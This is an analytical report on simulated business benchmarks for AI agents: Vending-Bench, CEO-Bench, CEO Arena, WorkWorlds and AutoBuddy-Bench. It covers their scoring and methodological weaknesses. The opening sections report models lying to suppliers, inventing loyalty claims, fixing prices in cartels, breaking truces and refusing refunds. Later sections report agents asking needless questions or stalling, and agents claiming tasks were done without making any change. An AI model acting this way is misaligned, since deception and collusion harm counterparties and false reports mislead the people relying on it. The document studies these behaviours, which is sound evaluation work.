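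Some agents also fixed prices with their rivals. The magazine Inc. quotes an email in which Opus 4.6 proposed charging $2.50 for snacks and soft drinks and $3.00 for water, "to avoid a race to the bottom". The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and kept its cheap ones secret. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. It recognised that price-fixing could break the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements. TechRepublic reports that it also broke 11 truces, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi.

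Deception and collusion have risen and fallen across newer models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined some cartels but used little of its predecessors' deception. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the tactics returned in the next model, Claude Fable 5, which lied about a competing quote and planned to make a rival depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds.

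### What a high balance measures

In Vending-Bench, a successful lie and a successful negotiation both lower the purchase price, though a shop owner would not normally regard fraud as a business skill. If a false quote lowers the price of cola from $1.00 to $0.60 a can, the profit on 11 cans sold at $2.00 each rises from $11 to $15.40. Refusing refunds also saves money, and there is little sign that it costs anything later. Andon Labs lists price, season and weather among the factors that affect sales, but not the machine's reputation.

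A model can score high without misconduct. GPT-6 Astra led the ranking in September, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. The prices GPT-5.5 cited were also accurate. Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers and still earned $6,280 less than Astra, so misconduct doesn't guarantee a high score either. These comparisons can't show how much of a dishonest model's income came from dishonesty, because the models differ in many other ways.

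The refunds alone probably made little difference. Futurism gives a balance of just over $8,000 for Opus 4.6 and just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, and a few hundred dollars in unpaid refunds would not account for that gap. Lies to suppliers could matter more, because a lower price applies to every later order. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less, as one would expect if deception raised earnings. But it also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, another Andon Labs test, so it may simply have been weaker at this kind of work.

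Running the same model under two sets of instructions would show more clearly how much misconduct adds to its balance. The current prompt tells the agent that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count. A second version could also require it to tell the truth, pay justified refunds and obey competition law. If the model followed these rules and its balance fell by $3,000, that would be a fair estimate of what it had gained from misconduct. The experiment would also help to interpret low scores, because a model that refuses to invent a quote may earn less even if it bargains just as well as a model that lies.

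The prompt also affects the agent's conduct, because an instruction to maximise one number encourages it to ignore everything else. A human player might also bluff in a game scored this way. But the goal did not require the agent to lie, and GPT-6 Astra had the same goal. The lies are good evidence that some models will deceive to reach a target in this simulation. They are weaker evidence of how models would behave in a real shop, because a model that believes the suppliers are fictional may see less reason to be honest with them.

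### Suppliers who believe what they read

CEO-Bench, which simulates a start-up in a market with fixed rules, raises the more basic objection that a supplier played by a language model may reward empty promises. A real wholesaler discounts large orders because they bring in money, but a language model has no business to protect and may lower the price simply because the agent's email is persuasive.

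Andon Labs' examples lend this some support. Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. It had been buying from competitors and placed only one more order. Claude World reports that the claim got it a 40% price cut. A real wholesaler could have checked its sales records before agreeing, or made the discount depend on the next order.

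The false quotes are a less serious problem for the simulation because real buyers also exaggerate competitors' offers, and real suppliers often cannot check. Vending-Bench 2 addresses another part of the objection by including suppliers who overcharge and mislead the agent, so the agent cannot get good prices just by asking. But harder bargaining does not tie discounts to what the agent has bought. A program could do that by giving each supplier a minimum price and granting loyalty discounts only on recorded orders. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* avoids simulated suppliers by having agents run businesses with real money.

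If the objection is right, Vending-Bench scores partly reflect skill at persuading a language model. That skill could favour some models over others, and the effect could change whenever Andon Labs changes the model that plays the suppliers. Sending the same negotiation emails to several supplier models would show how much the prices depend on which model answers.

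## CEO-Bench: running a start-up in a market governed by fixed rules

CEO-Bench is a simulated software start-up that an agent runs for 500 days. Formulas determine what customers do, so an agent cannot win better terms from them with empty promises, as it might from the language models that play suppliers in Vending-Bench. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (*CEO-BENCH*, 2026) designed it to test four abilities together: planning over a long period, extracting information from noisy data, adapting to change, and coordinating many decisions toward one goal. Most agents lost money. A short program with fixed prices and budgets earned more than any agent, though it had advantages they lacked.

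### A company called NovaMind

The company, NovaMind, sells software subscriptions. It starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent's score is the company's cash on day 500, and a run ends early in bankruptcy if cash falls below zero.

The agent gets one turn per simulated week and can take any number of steps in it. It has 34 tools for jobs such as setting prices, buying advertisements, funding development, renting server capacity and negotiating with large business customers. It calls these tools from Python programs it writes, and it can search a database of 19 tables, including orders, subscriptions and support tickets. At the start of each week, the harness erases the record of earlier actions and keeps only the opening prompt and a memory file that the agent can edit.

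The market has 26 groups of customers, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. Each customer has a maximum price and a minimum standard of quality, which the simulator draws at random from a range typical of the group. The agent never sees these preferences or how satisfied customers are, so it has to infer both from sales, cancellations, complaints and posts on a simulated social network.

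In simplified form, the company's cash changes each day like this:

cash tomorrow = cash today + subscription payments + income from in-app advertisements − servers and computing − customer support − development and research − advertising.

The full version divides the costs into eleven items. The company pays them daily, while each customer pays once a month, so growth uses up cash before it brings any in. In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 and later grew to $12.6 million.

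### One price rise

A customer subscribes if the product seems at least as good as they require at its price, and a higher price raises that requirement. Suppose NovaMind has 1,000 subscribers on a single plan at $25 a month, they rate the product's quality at 60, and the agent raises the price to $30. The quality scale and the numbers in the table are invented.

| Customers | Quality required at $25 | Quality required at $30 | Required at $30 after a competitor improves |
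|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50 | 54 | 56 |
| 300 | 55 | 59 | 61 |
| 100 | 57 | 62 | 64 |

At $25 a month, all 1,000 customers stay and the company collects $25,000 a month. If it raises the price to $30, the last 100 customers cancel on their next billing date, but the other 900 pay a total of $27,000 a month. An agent that looked only at the bank account would treat the price rise as a success.

The damage comes later. The simulator measures satisfaction as perceived quality minus required quality, and averages it with earlier days so that customers remember a bad week. Among the 900 who stay, average satisfaction gradually drops from 8.3 to 4.3. Satisfied customers improve the company's reputation, dissatisfied ones harm it, and each cancellation does extra damage. Reputation then affects growth:

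new prospects = reputation × market conditions × (effect of advertising + referrals from current customers).

The same advertising budget now brings in fewer people than it would have at the old price, and fewer subscribers are left to recommend the product.

Competitors also sometimes improve their products, which raises the quality customers expect. If every requirement rises by 2, another 300 customers leave and monthly income falls to $18,000. At the old price, all 1,000 would have stayed. The agent sees many cancellations weeks after its decision and has to work out whether the price, a competitor or an overloaded server caused them.

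### Why formulas decide almost everything

Chen and colleagues wanted actions to have consistent effects, so negotiations with large customers follow fixed rules. Suppose a customer would pay at most $40 per user, given its budget and the product's quality. Its first counter-offer might be $24, and if each further round halves the remaining gap to $40, the next two are $32 and $36. If the agent bargains for too long, the customer stops replying. Flattery and false claims don't change these numbers, but an agent can learn from past negotiations how much similar customers will pay.

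Chance still strongly affects, for example, how many prospects arrive each day and how long a research project takes. A *random seed* is a number that fixes the sequence of chance events in a program. Each part of CEO-Bench has its own random number generator, so with the same seed, market research reveals the same customer groups in the same order whatever else the agent does.

The main exception to the fixed rules is social media. The simulator scores how each customer group reacts to the text of the agent's posts, and the reaction changes the number of new prospects, though only within set limits.

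Fixed rules also narrow what the test covers. The simulation reduces NovaMind's product to a single quality score, because Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to evaluate a model's ideas for changing a product. The agent therefore decides how much to spend on development but not what to build. The simulation also leaves out legal compliance, security and raising money from investors.

### The results

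The July 2026 results cover 16 models, with three runs each. The table shows a selection.

| Agent | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankruptcies | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15,756,408 | – | 500 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12,630,078 | 1 of 3 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11,313,982 | 2 of 3 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,399,209 | 1 of 3 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,346 | 0 of 3 | 500 |
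| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,126 | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $64,459 | 1 of 3 | 471 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $59,625 | 2 of 3 | 286 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $43,598 | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,260 | 2 of 3 | 401 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 | 36 |

Only three models had a run that ended above $1 million, and four went bankrupt in every run. GPT-5.5 reached $6.58 million partway through the simulation, but its only run to avoid bankruptcy ended with $33,260. That looks like a lapse of judgement, because an agent can always see its cash balance. If it had cut its spending to the minimum at the peak, it would probably have kept most of the money.

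A company that did almost nothing might have beaten most of the models. Qwen 3.7 Max came fourth after losing about $1,270 a day on average, and an agent with no customers would have matched it if its fixed costs were the same amount. Chen and colleagues report no baseline for such an agent, so it is hard to tell whether a balance of a few hundred thousand dollars reflects any skill.

### A tuned program and an impossible plan

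The rule-based program follows one plan throughout the simulation. It charges $12, $25 and $55 a month for its three subscription plans and sells to a single group of customers. It spends $6,000 a day on improvements for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to it. It adjusts server capacity to recent use and stops all optional spending if cash drops to $100,000. It does no market research and ignores large business customers.

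Chen and colleagues found this plan by testing all 24 combinations of two price lists, two choices of customer group, three levels of spending and two cash floors. They ran each combination for 500 days and reported the best. All 24 runs used seed 42, the same seed as the agents' runs. The program also advertises on the best channel for its customers, which it looks up in a simulator table that the agents cannot see.

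An agent gets one attempt per run and has to discover all this while paying the company's bills, so the comparison is poor evidence that agents manage worse than a simple rule someone could write in advance. It does show that very simple actions could make at least $15.8 million. Claude Fable 5 reached 80% of that. A fairer test would choose the program's settings on one set of seeds and score it on others, which would cost little because the program makes no language-model calls.

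At the other extreme, Chen and colleagues estimate that NovaMind could finish with at most about $2.2 billion. They assume it wins nearly every customer in all 26 groups, charges the highest price each will accept, and keeps them through all 16 monthly billing dates. This gives revenue of $6.69 billion and costs of $2.16 billion. They then multiply the remaining $4.53 billion by 0.49 to allow for cancellations, slow negotiations and the time it takes to find customers.

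No company could carry out that plan, because it starts all ten kinds of research project on the first day, at a total cost of $9.2 million, when NovaMind has $1 million. Chen and colleagues describe the figure as an approximate headroom calculation, not a strategy shown to work. Claude Fable 5 achieved 0.6% of this estimate, but the true ceiling could be far lower. The estimate is more useful for showing where revenue could come from. Large business customers supply 71% of its revenue, and the rule-based program never sells to them, so $15.8 million is unlikely to be close to the limit. Neither reference point shows how well a competent person would do, and the results include no human player.

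### The best of three runs

CEO-Bench ranks models by their best run, which is a little like using pass@k. This favours agents that take large risks. An agent that makes $11 million in a third of its runs and goes bankrupt in the rest has a 70% chance of at least one success in three runs. It will usually rank above an agent that makes $3 million every time, though most business owners would prefer the second.

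GPT-5.6 Sol, whose record resembles the first agent's, made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. The table shows how its rank depends on the measure.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol's result | Rank among 16 models |
|---|---|---|
| Best run | $11.3 million | 2nd |
| Average of three runs, counting bankruptcy as zero | $3.8 million | 2nd |
| Middle run of three | Bankrupt | Joint last, with seven others |
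| Average days survived | 294 | 11th |

Claude Fable 5 still ranks first by average final cash, with between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. The range is wide because the published table gives only the best balance and the number of bankruptcies. By days survived, Fable ranks fifth, and Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 tie for first. But survival alone is a poor measure, because an agent can survive by spending very little and letting the company shrink. Average final cash is a suitable measure if the owner can afford to lose the $1 million; otherwise, the median run is more suitable.

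Three runs are also too few to show that Fable is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, since two bankruptcies in three runs are compatible with a true bankruptcy rate anywhere from about 10% to 99%. The runs used a single seed, so all the agents faced the same market, and a strategy that worked there might fail in another. Cost partly explains the small number of runs and seeds, but Fable's best run cost $265 in model fees, so ten runs with different seeds would cost roughly $2,650.

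### Scores that fell between June and July

The first results, from June 2026, were much higher than those from July. 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the full June table. Some of its figures appear below beside the July ones.

| Agent | Best run, June | Best run, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47,148,164 | $12,630,078 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27,777,568 | $2,399,209 |
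| GPT-5.5 | $21,297,707 | $33,260 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $417,918 | $365,346 |
| Rule-based program | $15,756,408 | $15,756,408 |

In June, three models beat the program, and in July none did. The best of three runs can vary a lot by chance, but the best results of the three leading models fell by 73%, 91% and over 99%, which suggests that the simulator or the harness also changed. One rule that may have changed concerns the quota in each plan, which limits how much a customer can use the product. Chen and colleagues' formulas describe the effect of a small quota in two ways. One subtracts a limited amount from the quality that the customer perceives, while the other scales down all of that quality, which makes it much harder to profit by selling plans that deliver almost nothing.

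If the simulator did change, the program's score may not be comparable with the models' scores. The program's score is the same to the dollar in both tables, so either the change didn't affect the program or nobody reran it. If nobody reran it, the program and the models operated in different markets.

Fable's June score of $47 million also partly reflects a second model's answers. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, one of Fable's three runs stopped because the model refused to continue, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests in the other two.

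### A second market, with newer models

The July table includes no GPT-6 models. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra in a separate 500-day simulation, in which eight companies start with $500,000 each and sell to the same customers. It also uses explicit rules, but it runs three seeds and ranks each agent by its average score over 24 outcomes. The score is a company's final cash plus the resale value of its unsold stock, minus its initial value, so zero means breaking even.

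GPT-6 Astra gained an average of $117,000, GPT-5.6 Sol $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max $8,000. A program with a fixed policy lost $47,000 and came fourth, ahead of five of the eight models. The worst model, Doubao Seed 1.8, lost $435,000. GPT-5.6 Sol survived all 24 runs, so despite its bankruptcies in CEO-Bench, it does not fail in every simulated business.

Yan and colleagues chose their program's settings in 75 simulated markets separate from the test markets. This makes it a fairer comparison than NovaMind's program, and the best models beat it. The comparison is still imperfect because the markets used to choose the settings had nine companies and the test markets had eight, which may have made the test easier for the program.

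A company's results in a shared market also depend on its competitors. When GPT-6 Astra took the program's place, the other seven companies' combined score rose by an average of $350,000. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell by $221,000, apparently because Sol won more of their customers. An agent's profit may therefore come partly from taking rivals' customers.

### Which skills separated the agents

Final cash reflects the combined effect of all the agent's decisions, so Chen and colleagues also looked for signs of particular skills. They compared Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the strongest models in the June results apart from Fable, with the rest.

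For the best of these measures, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of advertising money that went to the channel that worked best for each customer group. NovaMind can advertise on five channels, and an agent can find the best one for each group by comparing past spending with the customers it brought in. An agent that chose at random would average 20%, and most models did worse. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did better than the other models. Because the simulator contains the right answer, this measure shows directly whether an agent allocated its advertising money well, but not whether an agent with a low share misread the data or never looked at it.

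Each week, the agents also had to predict their cash four weeks ahead. Opus 4.8 had the smallest average error over the first four weeks, and stronger models generally made better forecasts. Forecast accuracy is a reasonable test of whether an agent understands the consequences of its actions, but a company that does very little is also easier to predict.

The other two measures depend on particular words the agent writes. To judge how fast an agent adapts, Chen and colleagues timed how long the agent took to write "competitor" in its files after a competitor first improved its product. To judge planning, they counted how often the agent wrote "if". Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did well on both, but an agent can notice a competitor without responding sensibly. Claude Opus 4.7 was also quick to mention competitors, yet it reacted to setbacks mostly by saving cash and finished its best July run with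 $70,620.

The agents' own programs are better evidence of planning. On day 231, Opus 4.8 calculated renewal rates separately for its loyal and marginal subscribers. On one plan, all 10,613 marginal customers due to pay had cancelled, while on another, 97% of the loyal ones had stayed. Opus used these rates to forecast the next week's income. On day 469, Claude Fable 5 modelled its last weeks under several assumptions. Its central forecast was $12.60 million, and the final figure was $12.63 million. The company's cash was barely changing by then, so the forecast was easier than it looks.

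An agent that understands the market well can spend its development money more effectively. When NovaMind improves its product for everyone, competitors may copy between 20% and 50% of the improvement, which raises customers' expectations. Improvements aimed at one customer group are harder to copy. Opus 4.8 spent 51% of its development money on these targeted improvements, compared with 25% for Qwen 3.7 Max and 11% for Grok 4.20. The rule-based program spent 97% on them, which probably helps to explain its success.

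All these comparisons involve only a few models, and GPT-5.5's July results weaken the link between the four skills and success. GPT-5.5 had seemed good at all four, but it made millions of dollars and then lost nearly all of it.

### Fewer competitors, fewer days and other harnesses

To see what made the task hard, Chen and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 against weaker competitors, against competitors that could not copy NovaMind's improvements, and with no competitors. The task was generally easier with weaker competition and much easier with none. Keeping up with a changing market is therefore a large part of the difficulty, at least for this model.

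Chen and colleagues then shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the agents to maximise cash. In the July version, no model they tested finished with more cash than it started with, so the long horizon alone does not explain the failures. They conclude that most models are also weak at coordinating decisions towards a short-term goal.

That conclusion may be too strong, because 50 days leave little time to recover an investment. Customers pay monthly, and even Fable's $12.6 million run had lost more than a third of its starting cash by day 30. If hardly any strategy can turn a profit so quickly, the best choice is to spend almost nothing and finish just below $1 million. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 made a profit over 50 days in the June version, which suggests that a profit was possible then. Running the rule-based program and an idle company for the same 50 days would show how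 badly the agents did.

Changing the harness had a large effect too. Chen and colleagues wrote their own because OpenCode and Pi, two open-source harnesses, did not manage the agent's context reliably for 500 days. The same models took far fewer actions and earned less in Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, than in the custom harness. Chen and colleagues suspect that the products' built-in instructions, written for software engineering, caused this. Someone who used Claude Code to run NovaMind would therefore probably get a worse result than the published score, while a harness designed for business might produce a better one.

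### Other simulated businesses

Several other teams built year-long business simulations in 2026. In *YC-Bench* (2026), the agent runs a start-up and must infer its employees' hidden skills from how their tasks turn out. The same actions always have the same results, which removes one source of variation between runs. SuanNi's *How Top AI Models Survived a Year‑Long Virtual Startup Simulation* reports that each company began with $200,000 and eight employees, and that only three of twelve models ended the year with a profit.

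Two others simulate online shops. *MerchantBench* (2026) follows individual orders for 365 days and takes its goods from 98,843 real product records. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) gives the agent ¥100,000 and up to four stores on a simulated Chinese marketplace, where it bargains with suppliers, ships orders and handles returns. Besides the final balance, the benchmark scores six abilities separately, including negotiation, fraud avoidance, cash flow and learning over the year. These scores should be more informative than a count of the word "if", because they would clearly show when an agent bargains well but runs out of cash.

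Most of the models tested in YC-Bench, CEO-Bench and CEO Arena could not run a company at a profit. These results are only loosely comparable, because the difficulty of breaking even depends on each simulator's costs and competitors. Three models appear in both CEO-Bench's July results and CEO Arena. GPT-5.6 Sol is the best of the three in both, but Claude Sonnet 5 beats DeepSeek V4 Pro in CEO-Bench and loses to it in CEO Arena.

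## WorkWorlds and AutoBuddy: building the company before the task

An agent running the start-up in CEO-Bench has to search the company's records and decide which ones matter. Most tests of office work instead supply the files needed for each task. In GDPval, a test of professional work, the experts who write the tasks also choose the reference files.

An expert who chooses the files for an agent has already done part of the work. In the expense claim for two nights in a hotel, an expert who provides the hotel bill and the current travel policy has searched the firm's documents, recognised the right policy and set aside last year's version. The agent only has to apply the cap, so its success is weak evidence that it could do the same job starting from all the shared folders an employee can open. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) instead gives agents large collections of files, and 67.5% of its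 tasks require the agent to explore the folders, though that share reflects the designers' choice of tasks.

### A company with a date and a seat

In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) measured how much the choice of files changes agents' scores. In September 2026 they reported on PharmaCo, a pharmaceutical company they had reconstructed from a real company's donated records. They removed identifying details and rewrote the material, so no record matches a real product, filing or person. The files cover manufacturing, quality control, suppliers and regulatory work, and many are unrelated to any of the test's tasks.

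Three settings determine what an agent can see and change in the company. The *revision* is the version of the company's materials, the *date* determines which events have already happened, and the *seat* is one employee's job and permissions. An agent in a quality seat might be able to open an approval record on the day it takes effect but not the day before. The researchers add a task only after fixing all three settings, so two tasks with the same settings start from the same workplace. TheAgentCompany, by contrast, resets its environment for each task and holds only the data its tasks need.

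Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, wrote tasks based on events in the company's history and merged them into eight, spread over six seats. The tasks include an audit of a supplier change, a shelf-life assessment and a response to a regulatory authority. The rubrics contain 72 criteria, all about whether the content of the finished document is ready for sign-off.

### Nine files or 775

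For each task, each expert also built the kind of environment that most tests use, by picking from the files the employee could see. The experts picked a median of nine files and could not add, summarise or rename anything. Half of the tasks belonged to employees with access to 775 files, so the experts had narrowed the search to about 1% of the files.

Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol each attempted every task eight times, four times with everything the employee could see and twice with each expert's files. That makes 192 runs, and 864 pass-or-fail judgements on criteria in each condition.

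| Result | All the employee's files | Expert-picked files |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Criteria for which the agent read the needed evidence | 72.8% | 90.4% |
| Criteria passed when it had read the evidence | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Criteria passed when it had not | 23% | 22% |
| Files and records opened per run | 28.6 | 15.2 |

The agent had to open every document in at least one sufficient set of evidence, and seeing a file name in a list did not count. An agent could still pass without the listed evidence, because it could sometimes reach the answer another way.

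Agents that had read the evidence did about equally well in both conditions. From this, Hua and Lian conclude that the agents' trouble was with finding evidence, not using it. They also calculated how the agents would have scored with all the files if they had found the evidence as often as they did with the experts' files:

0.904 × 84.2% + 0.096 × 23.2% = 78.4%.

This is slightly more than the agents scored with the experts' files, so the difference in access could explain the whole difference in scores.

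The calculation assumes that agents would handle the evidence they missed as well as the evidence they found. This may be too generous, because evidence that is hard to find may also be hard to interpret, and the 84.2% excludes those cases. If so, extra files could make agents somewhat worse at using evidence without the effect appearing in the table. Giving an agent all 775 files and a list of the ones it needs would show whether this happens, because it would remove only the need to search.

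The three agents also gained in different ways.

| Agent | Passed with all files | Passed with expert-picked files | Increase in evidence read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.5% | 85.8% | 12.8 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 65.3% | 78.1% | 17.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7% | 66.7% | 22.3 points |

Giving the models the experts' files cut Opus's lead over Grok from 14.2 points to 7.7, so a test that supplied chosen files would miss much of Opus's advantage. Hua and Lian attribute that advantage largely to finding evidence. Their explanation fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well. With the experts' files, Sol gained the most access to evidence, but its pass rate rose only 7 points and it still failed a third of the criteria.

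The failure to find evidence may not reflect a missing ability either. The agents, like GPT-5.2 in CoreCraft, may have stopped searching too soon. They opened fewer than 30 files and records per run on average, although WorkWorlds set no limit on tool calls and only three of 205 attempts ran out of time. Opus and Sol ran at medium reasoning effort, and a higher setting or an instruction to keep looking might have recovered some of the lost points.

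Results from other tests differ on whether finding or using information is harder. In *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026), a system that answers questions about a retailer's data was right 97% to 99% of the time once researchers supplied the evidence. But in τ-bench's banking tasks, even the best agent at launch failed more than half the time when given the necessary documents. Answering a question with a short answer may require little beyond the right record, while resolving a disputed payment also requires taking the right actions in the right order.

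### When the experts' files made things worse

On one task, called validation defense, agents did worse with the experts' files, passing 65.7% of the criteria compared with 78.7% with everything. They read the needed evidence equally often in both conditions, but when they had read it, they passed 78.6% with the experts' files and 92.9% with everything. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts left out related records that would have helped the agents understand the evidence. This is plausible, since a file can be useful without containing the answer. The main result does not depend on this task, because on the other seven tasks, agents that had read the evidence passed about 83% of the criteria in both conditions.

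The researchers caught a clearer omission before the runs. One expert's selection of files for the response to the authority lacked a document that all 14 criteria depended on, so the researchers added it. Without it, agents given those files could not have based their answers on the listed evidence, and their failures might have been mistaken for a lack of ability.

Hua and Lian also found that switching from one expert's files to the other's changed the pass rate on a task by 6.6 points on average, about a third of the gap between the best and worst agents. They take this as a sign that scores depend on who builds the environment. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experts had picked exactly the same files in three of the eight tasks. One of these, the shelf-life assessment, had the largest difference in the study. Its scores work out at 66.7% and 80.0%, a difference that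 must be due to chance because the files were identical.

Chance could explain most of the other differences too. Each expert's score on a task is based on only 30 to 84 judgements. If those judgements were independent, the scores would differ by 6 or 7 points on average even if both experts had chosen identical files. The average ignores which expert's files did better, so it would almost never be zero. Over all eight tasks, the two experts' selections raised scores by nearly the same amount, 9.1 and 8.2 points.

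The central comparison has stronger evidence behind it. Scores rose with the experts' files on seven of the eight tasks, and the overall gain stays between 6.4 and 11.8 points when any one task is left out. But with so few tasks, the 95% interval for the gain is wide, from 1.0 to 15.6 points. All eight tasks also come from one company in an industry with unusually many long documents. The results might differ with 50 chosen files instead of nine, or in an office where colleagues change files while the agent works.

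GPT-5.6 Sol graded most of the criteria, including those for its own runs. Experts who checked 240 of the grades agreed with 93.8% of them, and any favouritism would affect both conditions alike. There is no human score, so nobody knows how often an employee in the same position would have missed the evidence. Hua and Lian have released a fictional sample company but not PharmaCo, so others can repeat the method but not the experiment. The study cost about $18,000, mostly for the experts' time, which helps explain why few tests compare environments this way.

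### Requests waiting in the inbox

In WorkWorlds the agent still receives its task, but some new products are supposed to find their own. Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent*, from November 2026, describes an agent that keeps working after the user has switched off the laptop. Such an agent has to notice, for example, that a colleague asked for a report on Tuesday and that nobody has sent it.

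An earlier test, PROBE, required agents to search a simulated worker's data for an unstated problem and choose an action to resolve it. *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) reported a best score of 40%, shared by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. AutoBuddy-Bench, which a Microsoft team presented in November 2026, also requires the agent to carry out the work, which PROBE did not.

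*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) generates the organisation in four steps. First, a language model expands a short description of the business into a profile, and code uses the profile to plan the workforce. The generator then gives people dated jobs, accounts and access rights. Next, it creates events, such as experiments, payroll calculations and requests, and stores them in a database that can show the organisation as it stood on any date. Finally, it turns all this into emails, chats, calendars and files, with a language model writing the documents.

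Tasks arise from the events, and code computes the correct outcomes. In one example, an AI lab trains three models and has a rule that staff may only compare training runs that used the same data. Run B has the lowest error but was trained on more data, so the right decision is to promote Run A, the best of the comparable runs. The engineer's workspace contains the results, the rule and a colleague's request for a decision, but not the answer.

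The test world covers six months and contains 120 tasks for 44 employees. In 49 tasks, the agent must update business records such as support tickets, sales contacts or invoices. Another 54 involve writing or updating documents. The rest concern experiments and staff numbers.

### Counting what agents found and what they did

The agent starts with one employee's workspace on one date and lists the tasks it believes are outstanding. A listed task counts as found if the agent cites the record containing the real request. The agent then starts a new session for each task it found and carries it out, and a program compares the workspace before and after. An email counts only if it reached the right people, and a business task fails if the agent changed an unrelated record. The agent's report of success affects at most a tenth of the score.

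*Recall* is the share of real tasks that the agent found. *Precision* is the share of the items it flagged that were real tasks. The other flagged items are false alarms, which are requests somebody has already answered, requests to colleagues, and background material that requires no action. Grok 4.7 found 113 of the 120 tasks and raised 74 false alarms, so its recall was 94% and its precision 60%.

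The overall score averages the execution scores of all tasks, with every missed task scored as zero, so it nearly equals recall multiplied by the execution score for the tasks found. For Claude Opus 5.5, the product is 0.947 × 0.739 = 0.700, and the reported score is 0.698.

All 17 models ran in the same harness, three times each. The table shows a selection, with scores out of 100 and counts per run.

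| Model | Tasks missed | False alarms | Execution score on tasks found | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 12 | 73.9 | 69.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 53 | 69.8 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 7 | 67.6 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 7 | 74 | 67.6 | 63.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 13 | 54.8 | 54.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 127 | 47.1 | 23.4 |

False alarms do not lower the overall score. Claude Opus 5 ranks above GPT-5.6 Sol even though it raises about eight times as many. Most people would probably prefer an assistant that doesn't keep taking on finished work. The test also doesn't show what damage false alarms would do, because it doesn't let the agent act on them. An agent that reopens an answered request might send a document twice, or it might find the earlier reply and stop.

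### Missed, unfinished and unwanted work

The weakest models lost most of their points by missing tasks. About 80% of all misses happened on days when the agent had found other tasks, so the agent had usually overlooked one request among several. The best models missed few tasks and lost most of their points through errors in carrying out the tasks they found.

Agents perfectly completed about half of the tasks they found. In 18% they stopped to ask a question or reported that something was blocking them. In 15% they worked on the right thing but produced wrong or incomplete content, and in 10% they changed the wrong record, used the wrong channel or wrote to the wrong people. In another 5% they said the work was done without having made any change that counted.

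Some execution failures started when the agent wrote its task list. In one chat message, a colleague asked which training jobs had failed and why, and said they still hadn't received anything "by email". GPT-5.6 Sol left the email out of its description of the task. It later identified the failed jobs correctly but scored zero because it answered in the chat. Claude Opus 5.5 found the same facts, sent an email and received full marks. The harness instructed agents to reread the original request before acting, so Sol's omission was a real lapse, though it would matter little to a colleague who also reads the chat.

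Stopping to ask is harder to judge. GPT-6.1 Sol found more tasks than any other model but stopped to ask in 41% of those it attempted, compared with 7% for Opus 5.5. Some of its questions were unnecessary. It asked for more material in every attempt at three tasks about a list of risks, while Opus 5.5 completed all of its attempts at those tasks without asking.

Other questions were more reasonable. One employee received two requests from the same colleague on the same day. The colleague asked by email for every unsent invoice of 1,500 or more to go out, whatever its due date, and by chat for all unsent invoices that were past their due date. GPT-6 Luna treated these as conflicting rules, asked which one applied and sent nothing. The test counts them as two separate tasks, and Luna scored zero on both. A careful new employee might have asked the same question before billing customers, and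 in a real office an answer would probably have arrived the same day. In the test, the agent gets only one session per task, so the question ended the attempt. A low score from such pauses reflects caution as well as ability, and simulated colleagues who reply would help separate the two.

Chen and colleagues report that the five best models did worst on business records, earning 0.45 to 0.56 points per task compared with 0.67 to 0.75 on documents. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since models can earn partial credit on document tasks but not on business tasks. In some runs, the researchers also had to exclude up to seven business tasks because an earlier task had changed the same records.

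They also conclude that finding work and completing it are distinct abilities. GPT-6.1 Sol's results support this, as do those of Grok 4.7, which executes well but is bad at judging which requests are still open. The correlations across models are less clear. Execution scores correlate at 0.27 with precision but 0.65 with recall, so models that find more of the tasks also tend to do them better. Both estimates are uncertain because they come from only 17 models.

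The test also makes finding work easier than it would be in an office. The researchers used the answer key to limit the agent's search to the period between the earliest event behind that day's tasks and the latest request. Like the experts who picked files from PharmaCo, they have done part of the search. Each workspace comes from a day with at least one real task, so the results do not show how often an agent would invent work on a day without any.

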